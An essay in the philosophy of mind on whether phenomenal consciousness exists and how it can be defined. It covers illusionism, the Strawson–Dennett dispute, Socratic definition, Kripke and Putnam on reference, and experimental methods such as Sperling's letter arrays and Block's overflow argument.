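Schwitzgebel's curve shows how a concept can commit us to more than we notice. Its equation implied that it never crosses the x axis, even before anyone did the algebra. Similarly, the phrase "the obvious feature of these examples" doesn't mention physics, but someone who thought hard enough about that feature might find that nothing physical could have it.

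Kammerer has also suggested where such a commitment could come from. As Frankish summarises the idea, we are born with a rough theory of perception. According to this theory, a man who hallucinates a dagger is in the same state of mind as a man who sees one, except that there is no dagger. Likewise, a woman who hallucinated a headache would be in the same state of mind as someone with a real headache. But to be in that state of mind is to have a headache, so she would have one. We conclude that a headache can't be an illusion, and on Kammerer's account we would conclude this even if it were false. This would explain why people find illusionism so hard to believe, though Frankish accepts that it doesn't show illusionism to be true.

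It is hard to tell whether a commitment like this is part of a word's meaning or just something people believe about the thing it names. Jesse Prinz, a physicalist and a realist, holds that we learn words such as "pain" from examples. If the examples turn out to be physical states, he says, then the words refer to those states, and realism is true. Frankish replies that a word we learn from examples can also carry a description. A believer at a séance may point at a piece of cheesecloth and say "that kind of ectoplasm", meaning the ghostly substance that mediums claimed to produce, but there is still no ectoplasm. Schwitzgebel's ancient stargazers, by contrast, were wrong about stars that did exist.

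Kammerer's view requires "phenomenal consciousness" to be like "ectoplasm", a word for something that turned out not to exist, while Schwitzgebel's requires it to be like "star", a word for something real that people once misdescribed. If pains turned out to be physical states that realists had always misdescribed, Prinz would say that pains are physical states, but other realists would say that the theory had left out the pain. So realists may not all mean the same thing by "phenomenal consciousness", and an illusionist may be denying what some of them believe while only renaming what others believe.

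Kammerer's Ulysses then meets the Sirens, who tempt him to redefine his terms so that he can call himself a weak sort of realist. Kammerer thinks he should resist, but the philosopher Walter Veit has chosen otherwise. In *What is consciousness?*, Veit agrees with illusionists that introspection distorts our understanding of consciousness, but he goes on using words such as "qualia" and "feelings". Frankish thinks this is a mistake, because philosophers coined such terms to mark a contrast with functional ones. Their disagreement seems to be mostly about words.

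*Eliminativism about consciousness* (Irvine and Sprevak 2018) separates the claim that consciousness doesn't exist from the claim that serious science should stop talking about it. Someone could accept either claim without the other. Frankish thinks that scientists might be wise to give up talk of phenomenal properties, but that the rest of us will surely carry on with it. He compares it to the way we talk about plays. After a performance of *King Lear*, a woman says that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. She isn't making a mistake, even though there was no anguish on the stage, because she is talking about the anguish in the story and not the actor's words and gestures.

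### Strawson and Dennett

In his 2018 essay "The Consciousness Deniers," published in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Galen Strawson observed that most of the people he called deniers reject the label. They say that of course consciousness exists, but according to Strawson they mean something that excludes qualia.

In *'Magic, Illusions, and Zombies'* (2018), a letter published with Strawson's answer, Dennett protested that Strawson had misrepresented him. Strawson had written that if Dennett was right, no one had ever really suffered. Dennett replied that "of course, consciousness exists; it just isn't what most people think it is". He denied only that there is conscious experience in Strawson's sense, which involves direct acquaintance with special qualities. Strawson holds that we know something fundamental about the nature of experience just by having it. Dennett compared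 this to cancer patients thinking they know something fundamental about their cancer because it is theirs. They know how it seems to them, but he didn't think this could be weighed against what researchers find out.

Strawson answered that a zombie would have all the abilities and information that Dennett counts as consciousness, so it would be conscious in Dennett's sense, but it wouldn't feel pain if someone shot its arm off. He quoted Dennett's remark, in a 1991 book, that "We're all zombies", along with Dennett's footnote saying that it would be desperately dishonest to quote this out of context. Frankish replies that illusionists must accept that we are zombies in the technical sense, but that zombies would then have an inner life like ours.

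Dennett stated which sense of the word he rejected, so he wasn't switching senses without telling the reader. IAI News' *The Mysterious Reappearance of Consciousness* accuses the neuroscientist Michael Graziano of doing that, and the accusation is more justified than it would be against Dennett. Graziano had written that consciousness "doesn't happen", and he later denied having said that it doesn't exist. The article calls this "looking-glassing", a word it takes from Strawson.

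Even if Dennett was open about his meaning, one of his examples suggests that it isn't the usual one. He sensibly advised people who see a magician sawing a lady in half to look for an ordinary trick before they believe in real magic. But when we discover the trick, we say that the magician doesn't saw the lady in half, rather than that he does, only not in the way most people think. Dennett could answer that there was still a performance and that "consciousness" names it, whereas Strawson would say that the word names what seemed to happen on the stage.

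Strawson argued that consciousness can't be an illusion, because anyone who seems to have an experience already has one. John Searle made the same point, saying that with consciousness the appearance is the reality. Frankish replied that "it seems to me that I am in pain" can mean that I have an experience with the feel of pain, and in that sense seeming to be in pain is being in pain. But it can also mean that my mind represents me as having such an experience, and that representation might be false. For example, many people believe that they see everything in front of them in rich and stable detail, and experiments suggest that they don't. A realist can accept this and say that these people are wrong about how detailed their experience is, but not about having any.

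Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, argues that illusionism is harder to refute than most realists suppose, since illusionists can reject the claim that, in the case of experience, appearance is reality. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* defends realism and argues that "seeming" here can't just be a judgement or belief. Giving "seems" two definitions would not bring the sides together. Both agree that people judge that their headaches have a feel, but the realist thinks there is more than this judgement to both the seeming and the headache.

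### Is the word too vague?

Jacy Reese Anthis has a reason for denying that consciousness exists that doesn't depend on introspection. SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness semanticism* (2022) summarises the argument as follows:

1. The most common definitions of consciousness are imprecise.
2. People typically use the word as if it were precise.
3. So consciousness in the common sense doesn't exist.

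Anthis regards what he calls consciousness-as-self-reference as undeniable, but he denies that there is a property of consciousness of the sort Nagel's definition describes.

Even if the word "conscious" is imprecise, consciousness could still exist, just as some men are bald although "bald" is imprecise. Most people don't think baldness begins at an exact number of hairs, so they aren't surprised when a man with thinning hair is neither clearly bald nor clearly not. But people do tend to think that a snail either feels something or doesn't. If neither the meaning of "conscious" nor anything about the snail settles the question, they are wrong.

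An imprecise definition can still pick out something precise, though. Before chemistry, people might have defined gold as a heavy yellow metal that doesn't rust. That definition is vague, but there was already a fact about whether a particular nugget was gold, because the things they called gold were made of the same stuff. If the examples of consciousness have a similar underlying likeness, there may be a fact about whether the snail is conscious. If they are alike only in the way tables are, Anthis may be right about the snail. Frankish's theory gives Anthis some support, because Frankish thinks the physical property behind the illusion may be a jumble of things that have nothing in common except their effect on introspection.

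But a woman with a migraine would be a clear case of consciousness even if the word were vague, just as a man with no hair is a clear case of baldness. Ruth and Tom disagree about the migraine as well as the snail, so vagueness can't fully explain their dispute.

### Giving up the words

Ruth and Tom can try Chalmers's method of elimination and argue without the disputed words. They give up "conscious", "phenomenal", "experience" and "qualia". They also have to give up "feels" and "seems", because Ruth and Tom understand these words differently.

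Ruth can still say, "A machine could do everything I do, and process information exactly as I do, and yet lack something that I have." Tom says it would lack nothing. Neither of them has used a forbidden word, and they can't both be right, so they have a real disagreement. Strawson and Dennett had roughly the same disagreement about zombies.

When Tom asks what the machine would lack, Ruth has no word left for it. He may say that this makes her claim empty. She can answer that someone may be able to tell two wines apart but not describe either. Tom will point out that a chemist could analyse the wines, whereas nobody could examine Ruth and the machine and find the difference. This is a fair objection to her claim, but it doesn't show that she and Tom mean the same thing.

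They also still disagree about whether a theory that explained everything Ruth does, believes and says about her headache would leave anything out. Frankish suggests first trying to build a complete theory of why we make these judgements, and then seeing whether anyone still insists that something is missing.

Elimination gives a different result if Tom argues with Nina, a physicalist who believes in phenomenal consciousness. She thinks a headache is a certain way of processing information in the brain, and that people are wrong to think it private or indescribable. When they give up the words, they agree that the machine would lack nothing. They also agree about what happens in the brain and about the mistakes people make when they introspect. The only remaining difference is that Nina calls the process a feel and Tom doesn't. Kammerer (2024) notes in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* that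 on some physicalist views the difference between her position and Tom's is merely verbal.

Frankish thinks that Nina's realism collapses into illusionism unless she can say what makes the process a feel. Prinz thinks instead that illusionism tends to collapse into realism like Nina's. When two views can turn into each other so easily, they probably differ in little more than name.

Prinz and Frankish disagree about what would justify identifying pain with a process in the brain. Prinz thinks it would be enough if the two always went together and the process explained many of the facts about pain. Frankish also wants to understand why that process should hurt. He doubts that any physical theory will explain this, and suggests that some people may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality".

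## Must a definition be agreed before an inquiry can start?

The friend beside the pond wanted the two speakers to define consciousness before they argued about frogs. Socrates makes the same kind of demand in several of Plato's dialogues. In the *Euthyphro*, a man called Euthyphro is about to prosecute his father for murder. One of the family's workmen got drunk and killed a slave, and the father tied him up, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens for religious advice. The workman died of hunger and cold before the messenger came back. Euthyphro's relatives think it unholy for a son to prosecute his father, but he is certain they are wrong, so Socrates asks him what holiness is.

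Asked what holiness is, Euthyphro answers that it is what he is doing now. Socrates replies that he didn't ask for one or two examples. He wants the feature that makes every holy act holy, so that he can judge any act by it. Euthyphro then suggests that the holy is what the gods love. But he also believes that the gods quarrel, so the same act might be both holy and unholy. He changes his answer to what *all* the gods love. He then admits that they love holy things because those things are holy, so their love can't be what makes them holy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, Socrates expects a definition to fit every case, fit nothing else, and explain why the cases are what they are.

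Socrates also explains why such questions cause trouble. People can settle which of two numbers is larger by arithmetic, and which of two things is heavier by weighing them. They become enemies over right and wrong because they have no similar way to settle the matter. Ben and Carla had the same problem when they knew everything about a snail's nerves and behaviour but still disagreed about whether it felt pain when trodden on. The kind of definition Socrates wants would give them a similar way to settle their disagreement.

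Socrates takes the demand further in two other dialogues. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks whether virtue can be taught. Socrates says he can't know what virtue is like when he doesn't know what it is, just as someone with no idea who Meno is can't know whether he is handsome or rich. In Plato's *Hippias Major*, Socrates describes an insolent man, evidently Socrates himself, who keeps asking how he can call a speech beautiful when he can't say what beauty is. If the same principles held for consciousness, nobody could know that a frog is conscious, or what consciousness is for, until somebody had defined it.

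### A modern version of the demand

The philosopher Ted Honderich makes a milder demand, for an adequate initial clarification of the subject. In *Actual Consciousness* (2015), he suggests that theorists disagree largely because they lack one and so are answering different questions. The IAI essay *Consciousness, Actually*, which is so close to the book in argument and wording that it is evidently his, lists five leading ideas: qualia, what it is like to be something, subjectivity, intentionality (a mental state's being about something) and phenomenality. It concludes that each idea has advanced inquiry but that none makes clear what the inquiry is about.

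Honderich proposes that being conscious is something's being "actual". He asks readers to consider what it is for them to see the room they are in without attending to it, to think it must be nearly seven o'clock, and to want to hear the radio news. He admits that "actual" is a figure of speech, and he thinks a theory should then say literally what is actual and what being actual consists in.

Disagreement is weak evidence that people are discussing different things, since the two neighbours disagreed about a single noise in the attic. Honderich's clarification is also hard to use. Times Higher Education's *Actual Consciousness, by Ted Honderich* objects that if "actual" means existing in fact, then many things unrelated to consciousness are actual. Honderich can answer that his examples show which sense he means. But then the clarification depends mostly on the examples, and readers must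 be able to recognise what the examples have in common before they have a definition.

Honderich's literal account is no better as a common starting point. In a 2009 seminar, *Being Conscious is Something's Being Actual*, he held that when someone sees a room, only the room is actual. Many scientists think that a person who sees a room is conscious by having a representation of it in her brain. They could debate Honderich's account, but they could hardly accept it as a neutral description to start from.

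### Geach's objection

In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of a fallacy. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two principles that Geach found in the dialogues. One is that nobody can know that a word applies to something without being able to give a general criterion for applying it. The other is that examples are no use for finding out what a word means. Someone who accepted both couldn't be sure of any example until she had a criterion, and couldn't use examples to find one.

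Geach answered that "we know heaps of things" without being able to define the words we use to express them. A nurse knows that a screaming man with a broken leg is in pain, even if she cannot define pain. Geach also thought that a set of examples can sometimes explain a word better than a formal definition. Dylan Futter points out that Wittgenstein had already made this complaint about Socrates in the *Blue Book*.

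Scholars disagree about whether Socrates held these principles. In another dialogue, the *Laches*, he grants that soldiers who stay in line and face the enemy are courageous, and then asks what they have in common with courageous people elsewhere. Brickhouse and Smith conclude that he thought only an expert, who can judge cases in general, needs a definition. Wolfsdorf disagrees because the Socrates of the *Hippias Major* reproaches himself over ordinary judgements about speeches, which would be odd if he thought he knew they were right. Prior, in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998), denies that there is any fallacy, because Plato distinguishes strictly between knowledge and belief. If Prior is right, someone without a definition may not know which acts are holy but still have true beliefs about them, which would be enough to begin an inquiry. Neuroscientists can start from the belief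 that the man with the broken leg is in pain, without first proving it to Socrates's standard.

Geach thought that people need some common ground to begin. If they broadly agree about examples, he wrote, they can look for a criterion that fits them, and if they agree about a criterion, they can use it to judge examples. If they agree about neither, their discussion is futile, because they don't know whether they mean the same thing.

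Socrates' comparison with Meno in Plato's dialogue supports the need for a shared target better than it supports his demand for a definition. To find out whether Meno is rich, you have to know which man he is, but you can recognise him without defining him. Similarly, people with only a shared target can't say what makes something conscious, as a full definition would, but they are talking about the same thing. Because their targets may later diverge, they also need a way to notice when this has happened.

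Meno later asks how Socrates can look for something when he doesn't know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. A detective has the same problem and can usually solve it, because she can use a description, such as "whoever broke the window", to look for someone she can't yet name.

### Starting with a rough idea

In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Francis Crick, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch began by listing topics to set aside because scientists could waste a great deal of time arguing about them (Crick and Koch, 1990). The first was the definition of consciousness. They thought that everyone has a rough idea of what the word means, and that until scientists understood the problem much better, a formal definition would probably be misleading, too restrictive or both. They went on to propose that people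 become aware of an object when the neurons that respond to its various features fire in rhythm, probably 40 to 70 times a second.

A premature definition can do harm. In the seventeenth century many natural philosophers took water to be an element. If they had made this part of the definition, the discovery in the 1780s that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen would have implied that the sea contained no water.

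In a later article, Crick and Koch repeated the warning and challenged anyone who called it a cop-out to try defining the word "gene". Biologists started using that word in 1909. For decades they mapped genes on chromosomes by following traits such as eye colour through generations of fruit flies, without knowing what genes were made of.

Crick and Koch had no definition, but they decided a good deal about what they were studying. They assumed that the higher mammals have some of the essential features of consciousness, that it doesn't require language, and that self-consciousness is only a special case of it. Someone who used "consciousness" to mean the ability to describe one's own thoughts would have to reject all this. Critch's conversations suggest that such people exist, so "everyone has a rough idea" is true only if those rough ideas can differ.

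Crick and Koch also advised against arguing about what consciousness is for while scientists had only a vague idea of what it is, which is close to what Socrates told Meno about virtue. Crick and Koch were more willing to look for the brain activity that goes with consciousness. This makes sense, because they could look for it by comparing cases where people are conscious of something with cases where they are not.

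Crick and Koch's rough idea of consciousness was less helpful with light anaesthesia. They suspected that the brain may be partly conscious in some such states, which worried them because so many experiments on mammals used lightly anaesthetised animals. A definition alone wouldn't have solved this problem, because a researcher could define consciousness precisely as experience and still not know whether a lightly anaesthetised cat was having any.

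### A glass of water

In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel imagines Isaac Newton asking for a glass of water. Nobody yet knows that water is H₂O, but Newton means something specific by the word, namely the stuff that fills lakes, falls as rain and quenches his thirst. If someone demanded a definition that didn't mention rain, ponds or wetness, he could reply that nobody had one, and that he was talking about the stuff that needed one. Hoel calls Newton's understanding a naive definition and "H₂O" a scientific one. He thinks it is sophistry to demand the scientific definition before anyone has done the science.

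The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the theory behind this argument in the early 1970s. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) argued against the view, then held by many philosophers, that a word refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. He objected that the description might be wrong. Suppose people discovered that gold had looked yellow only because of an optical illusion and was really blue. They would say that gold had turned out to be blue, not that there was no gold. On Kripke's account, people use samples to fix what the word refers to. Gold is whatever those samples, or nearly all of them, are made of, and scientists find out later what that is.

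Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes and seas contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 an Englishman and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about what they called "water". Yet the Englishman was referring to H₂O and his double to XYZ, about fifty years before chemists on either planet could have told them so. Putnam concluded that what a person thinks doesn't by itself determine what his words refer to.

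He also described what a speaker assumes when defining a word by pointing to a sample. In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water". The speaker assumes that the liquid is the same as most of what he and other people have called water, and will withdraw the definition if the glass turns out to contain gin.

Philosophers call this view externalism, because it makes meaning depend partly on things outside the speaker's head. It is now widely accepted, and the New Statesman quotes the philosopher Sarah Sawyer as saying, "We're all externalists now." Putnam added that speakers can rely on experts. Someone who can't tell a porcini from a chanterelle still refers to the right mushroom, because other people can tell them apart. The magazine notes that this reliance on experts is a problem for his claim that "water" meant the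 same in the seventeenth century as in the twentieth, since nobody in the seventeenth century could have told H₂O from XYZ. Putnam can answer that the sample settles what the word refers to, with or without experts. People who want to know whether a snail is conscious are in Newton's position, because no expert can tell them yet.

On this theory, Ruth could let "consciousness" stand for whatever her headache, the smell of coffee and the sound of the radio have in common, and leave scientists to find out what it is. Schwitzgebel's definition by example is similar, but he asked for the most *obvious* feature that the examples share. Whether something is water depends on its hidden nature rather than its obvious features, since XYZ is just as clear, wet and drinkable. It is much less clear that a hidden nature could decide whether something is a headache.

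### Why headaches are not like water

Hoel assumes that when researchers point to consciousness, they all point at the same thing. For water, anyone can check this by comparing glasses. If Newton had handed his glass to a friend who thought "water" also covered gin, they would soon have found out. Ruth can't hand Tom her headache, so they can't compare headaches this way. SelfAwarePatterns' *Solving a problem requires not banishing the possible solutions*, a reply to Hoel, contends that "what it is like" is only a tag that many people accept while each understands it privately, and that their differences emerge once they elaborate.

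The comparison with genes partly answers this, because biologists couldn't pass genes round either and could only follow their visible effects on flies and peas. Researchers can also compare the effects of experiences in many people, such as what volunteers say about masked and unmasked words. But "gene" meant whatever caused the inherited traits, whereas Ruth doesn't use "headache" to mean whatever makes people wince and take aspirin.

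Crick and Koch set aside the question of whether two people see the same red. But they thought scientists might one day make it plausible that they do, if tests showed that both people sorted colours alike and if researchers knew exactly which brain activity goes with seeing red. This hope is sensible, but it assumes that similar brains have similar experiences. Researchers can't test that assumption directly, because they would need another way to compare the experiences.

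Kripke saw a further difference, which doesn't depend on privacy. According to Soames (2015), in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, his target was a theory of the 1950s and 1960s that identified pains, sensations and consciousness itself with states and processes of the brain. Its supporters compared "pain is the firing of C-fibres" with "heat is the motion of molecules". C-fibres are a kind of nerve fibre, and philosophers use them to stand for whatever process turns out to matter. Kripke argued that the comparison fails:

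1. If heat is the motion of molecules, it could not have been anything else, because a thing can't fail to be itself.
2. Yet it seems that heat might have turned out to be something else. Kripke explains this by pointing out that we recognise heat by the sensation it gives us. When we think we are imagining heat without moving molecules, we are really imagining that something other than heat gives people that sensation.
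3. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, it could not have been anything else either.
4. It seems that someone might be in pain while no C-fibres were firing. We can't explain this as we did with heat, because we recognise pain by how it feels, and anything that felt like that would be pain.
5. So anyone who identifies pain with the firing of C-fibres has to explain in some other way why pain seems possible without it. Kripke thought this would be very hard.

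If Kripke is right, a scientific definition of consciousness can't replace the naive one the way one did for water. If a chemist tells a man that the liquid in his glass isn't H₂O, he has to accept that it isn't water, however much it looks and tastes like it. But if a doctor tells a woman with a migraine that she isn't in pain because her C-fibres aren't firing, she will conclude that the doctor's theory is wrong.

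But the same point makes it easier to begin. Prospectors had to worry about iron pyrites, which looks like gold, but Ruth doesn't have to worry that she has picked out something that only feels like a headache. Even if Kripke's argument is right, researchers can still look for the brain process that always accompanies pain, since two things can occur together without being identical. Crick and Koch could therefore carry on with their research whether he was right or wrong.

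Some philosophers reject the argument. Frankish and other illusionists deny that an experience must be as it seems. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* contends that heat and pain are alike after all, and that they look different only because we tend to credit pain with properties of a different kind. Some patients' reports make it less obvious that pain is one simple feeling. After certain kinds of brain damage, some people say that a pinprick is painful but that they don't mind it, and may even laugh. Nobody doubts their word, but it is hard to say whether they feel what other people call pain. Pain may therefore involve several things that normally come together, and people could learn this from neurologists without having noticed it in their own pains.

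### When the meaning changes

Max Velmans agrees that an inquiry can begin with everyday examples. Once people have fixed what "consciousness" refers to, he says in Interalia Magazine, they can investigate its nature, and what they find may change the word's meaning. He follows the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1910 that to grasp the meaning of a thing is to see how it relates to other things, including its causes, consequences and uses. On this view, someone who learns what causes consciousness and what it does understands the word better.

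Velmans compares the term "consciousness" with "energy" and "time" in physics. Newton believed that time passes at the same rate everywhere, but Einstein showed that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. Physicists now understand something different by "time", but they still study what Newton's clocks measured. This fits Putnam's account if we separate what a word refers to from what people understand by it. Newton referred to water without knowing that it was a compound, and later chemists referred to the same stuff but understood more about it.

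The things a word applies to can also change. The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns, discussing his reply to Hoel with readers, mentions the word "planet". Ancient astronomers used it for the lights that wander among the fixed stars, so they counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. After Copernicus, astronomers used it for bodies that go round the Sun, so the Earth became a planet and the Sun and the Moon no longer were. People didn't lose track of the subject, because they could see which bodies had been reclassified, and Mars and Jupiter were still planets.

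With consciousness, the change may be harder to see. Velmans (2009), in *How to Define Consciousness*, complains that writers have let their theories intrude into their definitions. He thinks a definition should cover every conscious state and nothing else, and several definitions in the interview fail this test. Descartes took thought to be the essence of consciousness, which leaves out itches. Some writers use "consciousness" to mean self-consciousness, which leaves out a person absorbed in the view from a train. Others use it to mean knowledge, which includes everything the person has learned but isn't thinking about.

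People can use Velmans's rule to catch a mistake only if they already agree about the itch and the view from the train. They can keep a list of such cases and go back to it whenever someone proposes a new meaning. Kripke allowed that a few of the things people had called gold might turn out to be something else, in which case they would remove those from the list. He also allowed that the samples might turn out to be two quite different substances, in which case people might speak of two kinds of gold or give up the word. Anyone who decides that pains and colours have nothing in common could likewise say so and stop using one word for both.

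Two people can investigate whether frogs feel pain without first defining pain, by using examples to check that they are talking about the same thing. Suppose one of them proposes to see whether a frog pulls its leg away from a pin. The other can point out that a man with a severed spinal cord may jerk his foot back from a pin although he feels nothing. If the first speaker replies that the man must be in pain, or that the jerk is all he ever meant by pain, they are no longer discussing the same thing. If he agrees that the man feels nothing, they still share a subject, and he needs a better test for the frog.

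## What do researchers use as a working definition, and what does the choice decide in advance?

Most laboratory studies of consciousness depend on asking people what they see and feel, which researchers can't do with an animal such as a frog. An experimenter might flash the same triangle hundreds of times, so faintly that a volunteer sees it only about half the time. After each flash, the volunteer presses one button if she saw a triangle and another if she didn't. The experimenter then compares her brain activity when she saw the triangle with her brain activity when she didn't. Bernard Baars set out this approach in 1988, and researchers call it the contrastive method.

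Because the triangle never changes, a difference between pictures can't explain a difference in brain activity. Block's *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007) describes another way to keep the pictures constant. Experimenters show a face to one of a volunteer's eyes and a house to the other. She sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues found that a region on the underside of the brain, the fusiform face area, is more active while she sees the face, although both pictures are in front of her the whole time.

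### When "conscious" means "reported"

In these experiments, researchers use the volunteer's button press to decide which trials count as conscious, so report is their operational definition. They don't have to say what experience is, and people with very different theories can accept the results. But the volunteer's report is only a sign of her experience. This is easy to forget because nobody has a separate way to inspect the experience, whereas a shopper who judges a melon by its smell can cut it open later.

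A dispute about an unresponsive patient shows why the working definition matters. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues tested a woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her house, a scanner showed the same patterns of brain activity as in healthy people. A critic suggested that the word "tennis" had set off the activity automatically, but Owen answered that the activity lasted 30 seconds, until he asked her to stop. The neuroscientist Lionel Naccache objected that "consciousness is univocally probed in humans through the subject's report", and that nobody had collected a report from her. Block replies that imagining something on request is an intentional act, and as good a sign of consciousness as a movement would be.

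The scan could have shown that she was conscious if report is only one sign of consciousness, but not if "conscious" means "able to report". Block has good reasons for treating report as only one sign. People with the most severe forms of aphasia can neither produce nor understand language, yet they clearly see things and feel pain. He therefore prefers to ask whether a person has cognitive access to a state, meaning that her mind can use it, whether or not she can tell anyone.

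In their 2023 report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their colleagues discuss a further difficulty. A volunteer who reports seeing a triangle also has to attend to it and remember it. Brain activity that appears only on the trials when she says she saw it may therefore come from reporting the triangle rather than from seeing it.

Some researchers try to avoid relying on people's reports by running "no-report" experiments. They first find a sign that accompanies reports, such as a pattern of eye movements, and then use that sign in an experiment where nobody has to report anything. This removes the effort of reporting, but the researchers learned what the sign meant from reports. *The methodological puzzle* (2018) doubts that such experiments can settle whether consciousness requires access.

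### A question the test can't answer

After a brain injury, a patient known as G.K. could recognise a single object on either side of him, but when there was an object on both sides, he said he saw only the one on the right. Geraint Rees and colleagues showed him faces in a scanner. When G.K. denied seeing a face on the left, his fusiform face area was almost as active as when he reported seeing one.

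Perhaps G.K. experienced the face without knowing it, or perhaps activity in that area isn't enough for an experience. Block points out that both explanations predict that G.K. won't report a face.

Researchers can't choose between them just by studying people who are certain of what they see, finding out what their experience consists of in the brain, and then looking for it in G.K. Those people also have access to what they see, so researchers would first have to decide whether the brain's machinery for access is part of the experience or only comes with it, which is the question they wanted to answer. Block contrasts this with water. We can draw conclusions about water too far away for anyone ever to observe, because we are sure that our ability to observe water is no part of what water is. We aren't sure that our access to an experience is likewise no part of what the experience is.

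Block adds that a definition of "conscious" wouldn't help. If everyone agreed to use the word only for states a person can access, G.K. would not be conscious of the face, but we could still ask whether there was something it was like for him to have it in front of him.

### Twelve letters at a glance

The best-known evidence on whether people experience more than they can access comes from experiments that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. He showed people a block of letters, for example three rows of four, for about 50 milliseconds. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, people usually say they seemed to see all the letters, but they can name only three to five. Sperling then tried sounding a tone just after the letters vanished to tell people which row to name. *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance* reports that they could name nearly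 all the letters in whichever row the tone picked.

The volunteers couldn't have prepared by concentrating on one row, because the tone came after the letters had gone. If a volunteer can name at least three of the four letters in whichever row the tone indicates, information about at least nine of the twelve must have been in her mind when it sounded. By the time she has named four, the rest have faded.

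On Block's reading, the volunteer experiences all or nearly all of the letters, as she says she does, but can hold only about four of them in mind for long enough to name them. Block concludes that experience exceeds, or "overflows", access.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist, takes the opposite view. According to *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, he and his colleagues think the impression of seeing everything in detail is an illusion. The volunteer can attend to any letter she chooses, so she wrongly believes she experiences them all. Someone might similarly believe that his refrigerator light is always on, because it is on whenever he opens the door. On this view, the volunteer's brain held the letters outside the chosen row, but she did not experience them.

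Relying on report doesn't decide between the two, because she says she saw all the letters but names only four. An experimenter who counts whatever volunteers say they saw as conscious will count twelve letters, while one who counts only the letters they can identify will count four. Neither is misusing the method, since pressing a button marked "seen" and naming a letter are both reports.

She might also have seen twelve letter-like shapes without experiencing which letters they were. Then she would be right that she saw all the letters, but she would not have experienced any specific letters that she couldn't access. Supporters of this view have to say that the tone turns unconscious information about a row into an experience of it. That is possible, but it means her experience of the row became detailed only after the row had disappeared.

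The definition of access matters too, because Sperling's results can support Block's claim more easily on his later definition than on his first. The first required that information be "poised" for use, and every letter in the display seems to meet that requirement for a moment, since the viewer could have named any letter if the tone had picked its row. The later definition requires broadcasting, and the mind broadcasts only a few letters. Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, argued soon after Block drew his distinction that on some plausible readings phenomenal and access consciousness are the same thing, and that Sperling's experiments don't separate them. Tye (2008), in *Phenomenal consciousness and cognitive accessibility*, also denies that the results establish Block's general conclusion.

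Block also thinks we should prefer the view that makes the psychology and the neuroscience fit together best. If the activity at the back of the brain is the experience, and a more limited system further forward provides access to it, that explains why the volunteer seems to see more letters than she can name. But Dehaene can explain the same results with the same two systems, by saying that the activity at the back stores information she isn't yet conscious of. After several decades, researchers still haven't agreed on an answer, and *More than words* notes that critics have offered other explanations for the evidence on each side.

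Making access part of the definition of consciousness, as Mudrik and colleagues propose, would leave the disagreement between Block and Dehaene unchanged. As Phillips points out, "phenomenal" would then mean only "potentially experienced", so Block would need a new term for letters that the volunteer actually experiences but can't access.

### Four concepts and one letter

Most researchers want a concept of consciousness that they can use to explain it, so they avoid "inscrutable" concepts, which allow consciousness to be explained only in words that themselves refer to experience. Rosenthal and Weisberg match four concepts without this limit to four leading theories, and they argue that much of the debate between the theories depends on which concept is chosen.

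Suppose that a volunteer's display had a Q in the bottom row and the tone picked the top row, so she never named it. Rosenthal and Weisberg don't discuss such a case, but their concepts seem to have different consequences for it:

| Concept | Theory | A state is conscious if | Was she conscious of the Q? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Higher-order | the person is suitably aware of being in it | Only if she was aware of seeing a Q, and not just of seeing letters |
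| Functional | Global workspace | the brain broadcasts it to many systems that can use it | Probably not |
| Neuro-sensory | Recurrent processing | it involves feedback between neurons in the sensory areas of the brain | Yes if there was such feedback, whatever she says |
| Information-theoretic | Integrated information | it belongs to a system that is integrated enough to form a single whole | It depends on a quantity that nobody can calculate for a human brain |

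A researcher who starts with the neuro-sensory concept can discover that the volunteer was conscious of the Q even though her brain didn't broadcast it, but one who starts with the functional concept can't. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who developed recurrent processing theory, accepts that the person may deny having the experience, and he concludes that scientists should stop treating reports as decisive. Rosenthal and Weisberg object that his opponents can then describe all of his results as unconscious visual processing, and it is hard to see what further experiment would settle the matter.

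The workspace theorists face a different objection. A theatre director may struggle for days over how to stage a scene before the solution comes to her. Finding it took the flexible thinking that the theory ties to the workspace, but she seems to have done it unconsciously. Rosenthal and Weisberg also ask why broadcasting a state should make it feel like anything.

Integrated information theorists start from five supposed features of every experience, such as unity and definite boundaries, and work out what a physical system would need to have them. Rosenthal and Weisberg say that any theory can accept vague versions of these features, while people have little reason to believe the precise versions except that they suit the theory. The theory may also imply that an electrical power grid is conscious, which most people would take as a sign of a mistake. A supporter can reply that this is a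 discovery about power grids, but that will convince only people who already accept the theory's concept of consciousness.

Rosenthal and Weisberg find the reflexive concept the most promising, and Rosenthal proposed the best-known higher-order theory. They point out that the concept fits the usual methods of psychology, because the best evidence that a state is conscious is evidence that the person is aware of it. This fit supports the concept less than it seems to, because an experimenter who sorts trials by what people say they saw has already chosen to study the states people are aware of.

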